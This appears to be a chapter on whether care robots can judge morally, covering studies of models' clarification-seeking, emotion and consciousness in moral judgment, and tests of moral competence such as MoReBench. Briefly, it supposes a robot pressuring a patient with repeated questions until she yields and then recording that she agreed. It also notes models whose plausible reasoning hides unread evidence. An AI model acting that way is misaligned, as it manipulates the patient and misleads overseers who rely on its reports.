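Unless prompted, models usually answer without asking for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, on all kinds of subjects, and found that over half lacked critical information. Models asked for clarification in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. Yet in the first Kilov experiment, four of the six models were better than the public at naming information that would help. The difference may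 be that Kilov and colleagues asked them to name it. If so, a hospital could reduce the problem a little by making the robot list the information it lacks before it acts.

Models that have to request medical information tend to stop asking too soon. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results and other facts one at a time, over three rounds, before proposing a diagnosis and treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 per cent overall. On average, the models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, when the results that should guide treatment became available.

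Models that obtained more information also did better, but asking may not have been the cause, since a stronger model may be better at both. The team found that 91 per cent of the written reasoning it scored met a proposed standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise a robot by reading its explanations, because a model can explain its conclusion well without having read the decisive test result.

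Letting a model ask for more facts isn't enough either. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patients, showing them a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each, for 200 situations in total. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of them chose differently. When shown all the evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92 per cent of the time, while Qwen asked for more in half the cases, although none remained. The models were not told how much evidence was left, and Yang and Wu had no standard for which choice was right, so the disagreement shows only that the models differ widely in how readily they diagnose, ask or defer.

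Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing the fact it chose with one picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68 per cent of the time after its own question and 57 per cent after a random one. Those diagnoses were right 65 per cent and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. These differences may be due to chance. At most, choosing its own question made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, without making its diagnoses more accurate.

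These tests assess diagnosis, and a model that asks about blood counts may not ask why a patient is looking out of the window. Requesting a laboratory result repeatedly doesn't upset the patient, but repeated questions can. If a robot asks the woman once why she doesn't want the tablet, it is taking her seriously, but by the fifth time it is wearing her down. She might then swallow the tablet just to make the robot go away, and the robot would record that she had agreed.

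## Whether moral judgment needs feeling and consciousness

A nurse who had asked the woman five times why she wouldn't take her tablet would probably feel uncomfortable and stop. The robot has no such discomfort, as far as anyone can tell, so something else would have to stop it. Some philosophers think that this difference rules out moral intuition in machines. Their argument has two premises:

- A moral intuition is a felt response to what is at stake, or depends on one.
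- A machine feels nothing.

If both premises are true, a robot that instantly condemns the yoghurt is only imitating an intuition. Roeser and Kauppinen, who think people learn moral truths through emotion, would accept something like the premise about intuition, but Cecchini and colleagues leave feeling out of their definition of intuition.

The claim that morality needs feeling can mean that a judge needs feeling to reach the right verdict, to care about that verdict, to deserve a patient's trust, or to bear blame when something goes wrong. Research on people with unusual emotions mostly concerns reaching verdicts and caring about them.

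### When emotion is blunted

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients who had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 healthy people and 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt. The six patients were unusually willing to approve of harming someone directly to save a larger number of people, as in the footbridge case. Their judgments on other kinds of moral dilemma were normal.

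Other studies suggest that emotion affects these verdicts. Healthy people who sweat more while considering such dilemmas, a sign of emotional arousal, are less willing to endorse the harm. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, patients with ventromedial damage lack this response before endorsing the harm. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more aroused than other people and less willing to harm one person to save several. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links weaker concern for others with more utilitarian verdicts in people who have difficulty recognising their own feelings.

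However, blunted emotion doesn't explain everything about the ventromedial patients. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that they were also more likely than others to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Turning down money because the offer is insulting suggests too much emotion. The game also involved real money, whereas the dilemmas only asked what someone ought to do.

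Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex affects more than emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that patients with this damage tend to ignore intentions and judge attempts and accidents by their results. On a ward, someone who judged like this might blame a nurse who accidentally harmed a patient more than one who tried to drug a noisy patient and failed. In a care robot, this would be a worse fault than an unusual opinion about trolley problems. Missing emotion might explain the patients' judgments, but so might difficulty imagining what other people are thinking.

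The experiments also don't show which verdicts are right. A utilitarian could say that the patients judged the footbridge case better than everyone else because horror at pushing the man didn't distract them from the five lives. The patients were also conscious and still had some emotions, so their verdicts reveal little about a judge that has never felt anything. The experiments do show that people with blunted emotions can judge most moral cases normally. The tablet case seems closer to those cases than to the footbridge, since it doesn't involve killing anyone.

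### Knowing what is wrong without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and disregard for other people. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals with ten other patients there. He asked whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Even young children usually say that hitting someone would still be wrong but that talking in class would not. The psychopathic patients said that both kinds of act would still be wrong.

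Psychopathic offenders who condemned every act on a list as wrong regardless of the rules may simply have wanted to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the reason to do this by telling 109 offenders how many of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified those acts, though some components of the scores did.

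Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser also found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. They summed up their view in the title *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong But Don't Care*. But the dilemmas tested only whether the offenders knew right from wrong, and the evidence that psychopaths don't care came mainly from what they are like outside the experiment.

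Philosophers disagree about whether a psychopath who calls stealing wrong really judges it to be wrong. Motivational internalists think a sincere moral judgment must move a person at least slightly, so they would say he is only reporting what others think. Externalists think he can sincerely make the judgment and be unmoved by it. If the internalists are right, a robot can't have moral intuitions without some motivation to act on its verdicts. But it might not have to feel that motivation. A robot that reliably refused to hide the tablet, even when the daughter pleaded with it, would be motivated in the sense that its verdict controlled what it did.

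Feeling may matter more for learning morality than for applying it. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Their moral reasoning and behaviour were both poor, whereas people who suffer such damage as adults usually keep their knowledge of moral rules. The study covered only two patients, but the contrast fits Railton's view that people acquire intuitions through an emotional learning system. It doesn't show that a learner must feel the learning signals, since a reinforcement learning program also learns from signals of value and nobody has shown that it feels them.

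A language model learns from the writing of people who had emotions, so it can learn that patients hate being tricked without ever hating anything itself. This might put it at a disadvantage in a new kind of situation, where a nurse could feel that something was wrong before anyone had written about it.

### A robot with a number for guilt

In the early 2010s, a mainly Dutch team tried adding emotion to a medical reasoner. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe a system that scores each possible action by how well it serves the four principles of medical ethics:

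Morality(action) = Σ Belief(the action serves the principle) × Ambition(principle)

The ambition is the principle's weight. Autonomy has the largest, followed by non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

The team also divided autonomy into two parts. Negative autonomy, or freedom from interference, is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. Positive autonomy, the ability to make a considered choice, is a product:

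Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Each of these runs from 0 to 1, and total autonomy is positive autonomy times negative autonomy. Suppose the woman scores 0.9 for information, 0.6 for cognitive functioning and 0.7 for reflection. Her positive autonomy is then about 0.38. If the robot hides the tablet in her yoghurt, she has no information about what she is swallowing, so her autonomy falls to zero. METHAD could not distinguish a hidden tablet from one handed over openly, but this formula can, provided someone notices that her information score has fallen to zero.

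The emotional part then predicts how each action would make the agent feel. For each emotion, it combines the level the agent expects the action to cause with the level it has now:

Expected emotion = (1 − β) × level the action should cause + β × current level

Here β measures how much of the current emotion persists. The system compares the expected emotions with the ones the agent wants, and gives the action an emotional score of 1 minus the weighted gaps between them. Finally it adds everything up:

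Satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × the agent's own expected benefit + w₃ × emotional score

In an invented example, suppose it is the third evening, and the danger to the woman's heart gives hiding the tablet a morality score of 0.6 despite the loss of autonomy. Fetching a nurse scores 0.5. Without emotion, the system would hide the tablet. Now suppose it expects that hiding the tablet would cause guilt of 0.8 and that fetching a nurse would cause none. It feels no guilt now and wants none, and β is 0.25. The expected guilt is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so hiding the tablet gets an emotional score of 0.4 and fetching a nurse gets 1. If morality has a weight of 0.7, emotion has 0.3 and the agent's own benefit has none, the totals are:

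- hiding the tablet: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54
- fetching a nurse: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

The system now fetches a nurse. A programmer could have produced the same result by deleting the emotional part and subtracting 0.18 from any action that involves deception. The "guilt" is therefore just another weight, and there is no reason to think the system feels it. Some philosophers think a feeling is just a state that plays the right role in a mind, but human guilt has a much larger role than this number. It keeps a person awake, changes what she notices, and makes her want to apologise.

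Another problem is that the number represents the agent's own expected discomfort rather than the patient's. A nurse who left the yoghurt alone only to avoid feeling guilty would be acting for her own sake.

In tests, adding emotion to Moral Coppélia made its judgments more like people's but not clearly more ethical. The system matched expert ethicists in six medical cases before Pontier and colleagues added emotion. With emotion, it could reproduce the usual difference between the trolley and footbridge verdicts, which they attribute to how close the man on the bridge is. They compare this with a nurse who must choose between taking one patient to the toilet and feeding five others. Most people would feed the five, they suggest, unless the one patient was their own little girl. A care robot should not show this partiality, even though it is natural in a parent.

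In the largest test, the team asked 153 people how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. They also measured how risky and unpleasant each person expected the choice to be, and the person's honesty and humility. They fitted the system to half of the answers and used it to predict the other half. The full version predicted better than versions that used morality, self-interest or emotion alone. This is evidence that emotion affects what people choose, but a system can predict crimes accurately without being a guide to avoiding them. In the team's own example of the emotional part, the agent expects shoplifting to be exciting.

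### Whether a good verdict requires consciousness

Steve Torrance and Ron Chrisley think that designers of medical machines should "at least model, if not reproduce, relevant aspects of consciousness", as van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) summarise their view in *Machine Medical Ethics*. Torrance and Chrisley argue that human medical expertise depends on consciousness. Clinicians use it to judge the options in a diagnosis, plan treatment, imagine new courses of action, move flexibly and sensitively, and respond to patients with empathy. A machine meant to have similar expertise therefore needs something that serves the same functions.

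This seems right about people. A nurse can imagine biting on a tablet she didn't know was there, which helps her see why the woman would mind. But a task that people do consciously doesn't necessarily require consciousness. Computers can play chess without it. Torrance and Chrisley accept this possibility when they allow a model of consciousness in place of consciousness itself. A model of imagination might predict the woman's disgust without feeling any, so their conclusion is compatible with a robot that judges well and feels nothing. In the same book, David Casacuberta and Jordi Vallverdú likewise ask for machines that can detect and mimic empathy.

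Sanwoolu (2025) goes further in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, arguing that a machine can follow Immanuel Kant's principles without being a moral agent in his sense. She accepts that an AI system cannot be such an agent, because it lacks free will and cannot act out of respect for the moral law. But she compares it to a child who tells the truth by copying her parents before she understands why honesty matters.

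Kant's best-known test is whether a person could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle behind her action. Dancy, who thinks the force of a fact varies from case to case, objects that the test doesn't determine which facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu replies that people choose the relevant facts by practical judgment, and that language models have a functional equivalent. The models' self-attention mechanism lets each word's effect depend on the others, which is how a model can distinguish "lies" in "speak no lies" from "lies" in "he lies down".

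Sanwoolu illustrates this with a conversation she had with Google's Gemini in 2024. She asked it to find and test the maxim of Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini suggested that Harry was willing to waste energy, and condemned the maxim. When she asked for other possible maxims, it gave three more, including that Harry could not afford a better oven and that he would use this one only once. She concedes that Gemini often judged maxims by their consequences, which is not what Kant meant, and that it was only simulating sensitivity to morally relevant facts.

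The example is weaker than she suggests, even as evidence of simulation. Gemini mentioned poverty only after she asked for alternatives, and it had no way to tell which of the four maxims was Harry's. The same difficulty arises in the tablet case. If the robot's maxim is "hide a medicine whenever a patient refuses it", it seems to fail the test, since patients would soon start checking their food and the trick would stop working. But the maxim "hide a medicine from a patient who cannot decide for herself, if she may die without it" might pass. The verdict depends on which facts the robot includes in its maxim, and the ability to distinguish two meanings of a word doesn't show that it will include the right ones.

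Sanwoolu is still right that these are failures of judgment rather than feeling. Better training might correct them without making the model conscious. If so, a robot could judge well without feeling anything, though nobody has shown that one can do so reliably.

### Whether a machine can value anything

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms resemble moral zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experience. A moral zombie would do everything that a good person does and feel nothing about it. Véliz denies that it would be a moral agent, for the following reasons:

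- Someone must know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it.
- Someone who feels nothing cannot value anything.
- A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it is neither autonomous nor accountable.

Véliz thinks the values of an unfeeling algorithm are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance. This fairly describes Moral Coppélia. It is less obviously true of a language model, whose values, if it has any, are not written in a list. But her argument depends on the absence of feeling, so it would still apply to a more complicated design that also lacked feeling.

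The premise about pain is plausible but seems too strong. People born unable to feel physical pain can understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could reply that they know what it is like to suffer in other ways, and that a machine that had never suffered at all would be much worse placed to understand this. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how much experience a moral agent needs. A nurse who has never been confused or deceived about her own medicine must learn what this is like partly from what patients tell her.

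The premise about valuing is harder to settle, because it may depend on what "valuing" means. A robot that minds nothing values nothing if valuing something means minding what happens to it, but it could value the woman's trust if valuing means consistently protecting something, even when that means sacrificing something else. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, uses an account that lies between these two, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone who cares about a thing cannot bring herself to be indifferent to it because of who she is, not because of an outside rule. A programmed rule against hiding tablets would not meet this condition. A disposition that had become part of everything the robot did might come closer, but Wagner thinks genuine care also requires a self that another's suffering can affect.

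Even if Véliz is right, she shows only that machines are not moral agents, not that their moral judgments are inaccurate. A moral zombie gives the right verdict on the yoghurt every time. Someone who only wants a second opinion about the tablet may not mind that her adviser is a zombie, but a patient who depends on the machine every evening might mind.

### Trusting something that only seems to feel

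In papers published in 2009 and 2010, Mark Coeckelbergh argued that human morality already relies on appearances, because nobody can inspect another person's inner states. People judge whether someone is kind, sorry or responsible by how she looks and behaves. On his account, a robot that learned to give the appearance of emotion might have a place in people's moral lives even if it felt nothing.

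Coeckelbergh is probably right about how people respond to machines, but people usually treat the appearance of feeling as evidence of real feeling. A patient who found out that her nurse had been faking concern for months would feel betrayed, because she had wanted more than the appearance. Wagner adds that a convincing appearance can hide the fact that nobody is responsible for what happens to the patient.

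The studies that Wagner reviews suggest that the appearance of care has some benefits, but fewer than human care. During the pandemic, staff placed gloves filled with warm water in the hands of isolated intensive care patients to imitate human touch. The patients' oxygen levels rose and their blood pressure fell, though the study did not compare the glove with a real hand. In another experiment, a small Nao robot touched people's shoulders while they watched a stressful video. Their heart rates were lower than those of people it did not touch, but they were not significantly less distressed, and up to 36 per cent disliked the touch or would have preferred to do without it. In another study, people found chatbots that expressed empathy warmer but less authentic, which reduced their trust.

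Carlos Montemayor and colleagues worry that machines of this kind will resemble psychopaths, who may be good at reading emotions but do not care about them. The comparison is a useful warning about manipulation. But a psychopath is dangerous partly because he has selfish aims, and a robot need not have any. The robot's owner might have such aims, though. For instance, a hospital might want it to soothe patients into accepting fewer visits from nurses.

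When AI provides their care, patients may miss having a responsible person more than having a feeling one. Wagner cites an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one of three scenarios, with care from people, from AI under a doctor's supervision, or from AI alone. Patients trusted care from AI alone significantly less than either of the others. If they had mainly wanted a carer with feelings, they might also have distrusted the supervised AI, although the doctor could have supplied both the feeling and the responsibility.

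Wagner's definition of care explains this result. Carers respond to a patient's changing needs, treat the patient as a particular person, and are answerable for how they understood and met those needs. On this view, trusting carers means expecting them not only to perform well but also to respond properly when they have let the patient down.

Despite the title, Wagner concludes that AI that assists a clinician may be valuable if the clinician remains clearly answerable. Wagner objects mainly to AI that replaces the human relationship, and expects hospitals that accept such a substitute to gradually lower their standard of good care. For example, a ward might begin to count a visit from the robot as company. More data could support or undermine this prediction about institutions.

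Answerability is also easier than consciousness to defend as a requirement. A nurse is answerable for the tablets she gives out even if she feels nothing after a terrible night, while a kind visitor isn't answerable for them, however much the visitor feels. So the best part of Wagner's argument would still hold if robots turned out to have feelings, because a robot with feelings might still be unable to answer for what it had done.

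### What it takes to bear blame

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that AI cannot be a moral agent in medicine at all. They follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who thought that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with diagnosis and treatment options. The last question, they argue, belongs to someone who has publicly promised to use her skill for the good of the sick, and who can bear three kinds of responsibility:

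- epistemic responsibility, for how she applies her knowledge to a particular patient
- relational responsibility, for responding to the patient's suffering
- phronetic responsibility, for acting with practical wisdom, for instance by suspending a protocol to protect someone's dignity.

They argue that AI can bear none of these. It can estimate the probability that a drug will work but cannot justify giving the drug to a particular patient. It processes signs of suffering but does not experience them as a call for help. It also cannot recognise when to set a rule aside, and they think larger datasets or better designs will never enable it to do so.

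If machines feel nothing, the claim about suffering is the most convincing of the three. The other two are partly about what machines can do, so tests could provide evidence against them. Language models can give reasons for treating one patient differently from another and recognise some exceptions to rules, but they also overlook morally important facts. If Omeljančiuk and colleagues answered that this only mimics practical wisdom, their argument would depend on what they count as wisdom and would no longer show that a machine would make worse decisions.

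Omeljančiuk and colleagues consider several objections to their view. David Gunkel and John-Stewart Gordon argue that machines should not be excluded from moral agency for lacking inner properties such as free will, and propose looking at relationships instead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that the relationship that matters in medicine is a face-to-face encounter with someone who suffers, which AI cannot enter. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a robot at the bedside has entered such an encounter. It works only with the further assumption that both participants must be able to feel.

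Another objection is that clinicians also make mistakes, so little may be lost by relying on an accurate machine. The paper accepts that refusing to use a proven tool without good reason would be irresponsible, but distinguishes using a tool from deferring to it. People still have weaknesses when they work with AI, and the paper cites an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI system's confirmation of their first impression in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions. This is a good reason to worry about how people supervise machines, but it has nothing to do with whether the machines are conscious.

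A robot's lack of feeling seems to matter most for blame. A hospital can correct a robot, retrain it or switch it off, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to blaming it. When we blame someone, we usually assume that they could have understood what they were doing to another person and that they can regret it. If the woman finds half a tablet in her yoghurt, the robot could apologise at once, perhaps better than the nurse would. But she would have little reason to accept the apology if the robot felt no regret. She could still reasonably demand one from whoever had let the robot handle her food.

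## Testing a machine's moral judgment on clinical cases

Anyone who lets a robot handle a patient's food and medicine should first have evidence that it judges well. One way to get that evidence is to give the robot clinical cases and look at its answers. Hospitals do something similar when they interview nurses, but a language model has read far more of the expected answers than any nurse.

### Good answers and good reasons

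In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers by whatever process, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, told his university's news site, the UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

Even if a robot gives good answers, a hospital has reason to care how it reaches them, because a ward will sooner or later produce a case that no test included. A robot that objects to hiding tablets in yoghurt because it deceives the patient will probably also object to calling the tablet a vitamin, but one that has only learned that stories about yoghurt end in disapproval may not. This is why Haas and colleagues expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many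 people use it.

They describe three obstacles to testing for it. One is imitation, since models have read the questions that psychologists and philosophers use, along with the answers and commentary. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model copies the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Testers therefore need new questions, including some where the expected answer is wrong. According to the UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper offers a story few people can have written about, in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. Any such question, including the tablet case, stops being new once someone publishes it.

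Another obstacle is that moral questions involve many considerations at once, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning a surprise party, and whether it is Monday or Tuesday makes no difference. Models can miss a fact that matters or react to one that doesn't. Some have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended, and Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options alone could affect the answers.

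The remaining obstacle is that standards differ between cultures and between areas of life. Families in some countries expect a larger say in an elderly parent's treatment than families in others, so a test written in one hospital might count a reasonable answer from elsewhere as a mistake. Writing cleverer questions does not solve this problem. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort. May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

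### Changing one fact at a time

Haas and colleagues want each test question to have details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. In the tablet case, for example, the question is whether the robot should put the tablet in the woman's yoghurt without telling her, as her daughter asks. Most nurses would presumably say no, at least until someone has assessed the woman's capacity.

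In one variant, the woman herself asks for the tablet in yoghurt because she finds it hard to swallow. Nobody is deceiving her now, so the answer should change to "yes". In another variant, everything is as before except that it is Tuesday instead of Monday, and the answer should stay the same. A model that answers "no" to the original could respond in four ways:

| The woman asks for yoghurt | It is Tuesday | What this suggests |
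|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model responds to her consent and ignores the day |
| No | No | It has a fixed habit, such as objecting to medicine in food |
| Yes | Yes | It is unstable, or changes its answer whenever the story changes |
| No | Yes | It misses her consent and reacts to something irrelevant |

Only the top row shows how a morally competent model would answer. But a model that always answers "no" gets the original and the Tuesday version right, so it would score two out of three on an ordinary test. A better test would give a mark only when all three answers are right. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would earn that mark one time in eight, and would have less than a one in a billion chance of earning it on all of ten independent sets of questions.

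A perfect score would still not prove competence, because the model might be reacting to the word "asks". The tester could have the woman point at the yoghurt instead, or have her ask for yoghurt but not for the tablet. Each variant the model handles correctly rules out another shallow explanation, though some will always remain.

The tester also has to know which facts are irrelevant, which can be difficult. Even the flavour of the yoghurt can matter, because grapefruit interacts with some heart drugs.

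This kind of test is especially useful when people disagree about the right verdict, because they need to agree only on which facts matter and in which direction. That is easier than agreeing on what to do. For example, two nurses who disagree about hiding medicine from confused patients can still agree that the patient's own request matters and the day of the week doesn't.

### What researchers have been testing

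Few studies have tested models this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. The number of such papers had been doubling about every 14 months.

| What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked models for a verdict | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
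| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant facts | 23 |
| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 |
| Tested whether models knew when they needed more information | 3 |
| Gave models a raw stream of information | 1 |
| Checked whether the stated reasons had really produced the verdict | 0 |

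The bottom row is the most important for moral competence, which depends on how a model reaches its verdict. A well-argued answer doesn't show this competence unless someone has checked that the model's stated reasons influenced its answer.

Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the cases come with the relevant facts already picked out. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the rest. The Kilov experiments give this objection some support, since several models did worse when the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones. Over half of the papers used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, only 14 used cases from real life, and only five used anything other than text.

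The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so the situation may have improved since. But *Position* (2026), a more recent paper on evaluating AI moral reasoning, finds another gap. Researchers have made good progress in measuring which values models favour, but have paid much less attention to whether models can work out what those values require in practice. A robot might rank autonomy above every other value and still not recognise that a decision about yoghurt involves autonomy.

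Snoswell and colleagues would also give up on comparing models with a "ground truth" except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would ask instead whether a model is reasonable, which they break down into four conditions:

- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it treats morally similar cases alike
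- when it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

This suits medicine quite well, although clinical practice has more extreme cases than the argument might suggest. Reasonable nurses agree that it is wrong to force a tablet into the mouth of a patient who understands what she is refusing, so a test can mark it as wrong.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses 1,000 moral scenarios to grade models on their reasoning instead of their verdicts. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it has to act by itself. To build it, Chiu and colleagues hired 53 people with doctorates or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important to include, to −3, for something that would badly damage the answer. A second expert reviewed each list.

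A short invented list for the tablet case might look like this:

- +3: considers whether the woman can make this decision
- +2: suggests asking her why she refuses
- +2: distinguishes missing one dose from missing three
- +1: takes the daughter's worry seriously
- −3: recommends hiding the tablet.

The score is in effect the share of the total weight that an answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. The weights here add up to 11, ignoring signs. An answer that met every positive criterion except the one about asking her why, and did not recommend hiding the tablet, would score 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent. If the same answer also recommended hiding the tablet in the yoghurt, it would still score 55 per cent. This scoring is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but a hospital should not treat the score as a measure of how safely the model would behave.

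Twenty-three thousand criteria are too many for people to check for every model, so another language model, GPT-oss-120b, does the marking. Chiu and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 7,176 items. It scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for the group of answers where it did worst. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about eighty times as much. Kilov and colleagues object to using language models as judges of moral sensitivity, which they compare to students marking each other's homework. The objection is weaker here because human experts wrote the criteria, and the marker only has to decide whether an answer meets them.

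Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that models write before they answer. For some commercial models, they scored summaries because the companies don't release the full reasoning. The table gives the percentage of criteria that each of a selection of the 14 models satisfied, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Identifies what matters | Clear | Logical | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
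| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 56 | 60 | 52 | 68 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 32 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 56 | 51 | 39 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 34 | 27 | 29 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69 | 71 | 65 | 63 | 84 |
| Average of all 14 | 53 | 54 | 48 | 50 | 81 |

"Logical" here means explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. The models did worst at this on average and best at avoiding harmful advice. Chiu and colleagues attribute the stronger result to companies' efforts to prevent harm, though it probably also helps that a model can satisfy a criterion that only forbids something by leaving it out. In one failure relevant to hospitals, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about whether to use AI in mental health care left out the patients.

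Some of the differences between models reflect how much they wrote. In several families a smaller model beat the largest one, apparently because smaller models spell out steps that larger ones skip, and correcting for length partly reversed this. The scores also showed no clear relationship to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the results still suggest that a model that is better at other tasks may not be better at moral judgment.

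To check that the criteria did not favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a related set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They satisfied about 65 per cent of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 57 or 58 per cent for virtue ethics and for contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to. A nurse who thinks about what a kind person would do may therefore find a model less helpful than a utilitarian would.

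MoReBench comes closer to measuring moral competence than a test of verdicts does, but it still falls short, because a model could mention every relevant fact and then reach a verdict that depends on none of them. The quality of the models' reasoning was only moderately related to the quality of their final answers, even after correcting for length, and with so few models the relationship might be due to chance. An evaluator would learn more by combining the two approaches, marking a model's reasons and then changing the facts it cites. If a model gives the woman's refusal as its main reason for not using the yoghurt, its verdict should change when she agrees.

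### When people rate the advice

People often like a machine's moral advice. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version of the work. Nine hundred Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly different in nuance. In a separate experiment, 501 Americans slightly preferred the moral explanations of an older model, GPT-3.5, to those of other participants.

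Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that another team, which included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton business school, compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's. The team found no significant difference in how valuable students, ethics experts and people recruited online thought the advice was.

Such ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a quick reader might dislike an answer Appiah had thought about at length, and he saw no reason to trust the average of such reactions over Appiah's judgment. Terwiesch himself said it was hard to separate the appeal of the advice from how a model delivers it.

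Style probably explains some of the difference. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, though according to The Decoder this was not the only factor. A similar dispute followed an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, which compared GPT-4's answers to moral questions with those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the model's high ratings to its language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a related tendency. People may see an understanding mind in any text that is fluent and responsive enough, just as they see faces in clouds. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that knowing the source also makes a difference.

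Researchers could reduce the effect of style by having one editor rewrite all the advice before anyone rates it. They could also add a moral mistake to some of the fluent answers and check whether raters notice. If raters miss the mistakes, a hospital can learn very little from high ratings.

The ratings have some value, because advice that patients and families find thoughtful is more likely to help them, and a model that most people found callous would be a bad choice for a ward. But a newspaper columnist is an odd standard for a care robot. Appiah writes about people he will never meet, for readers who have time to think, and nobody acts on his column at a bedside within a minute. The ratings also come from bystanders, while the person who would eat the yoghurt has the most at stake in the tablet case.

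### Models and physicians on the same cases

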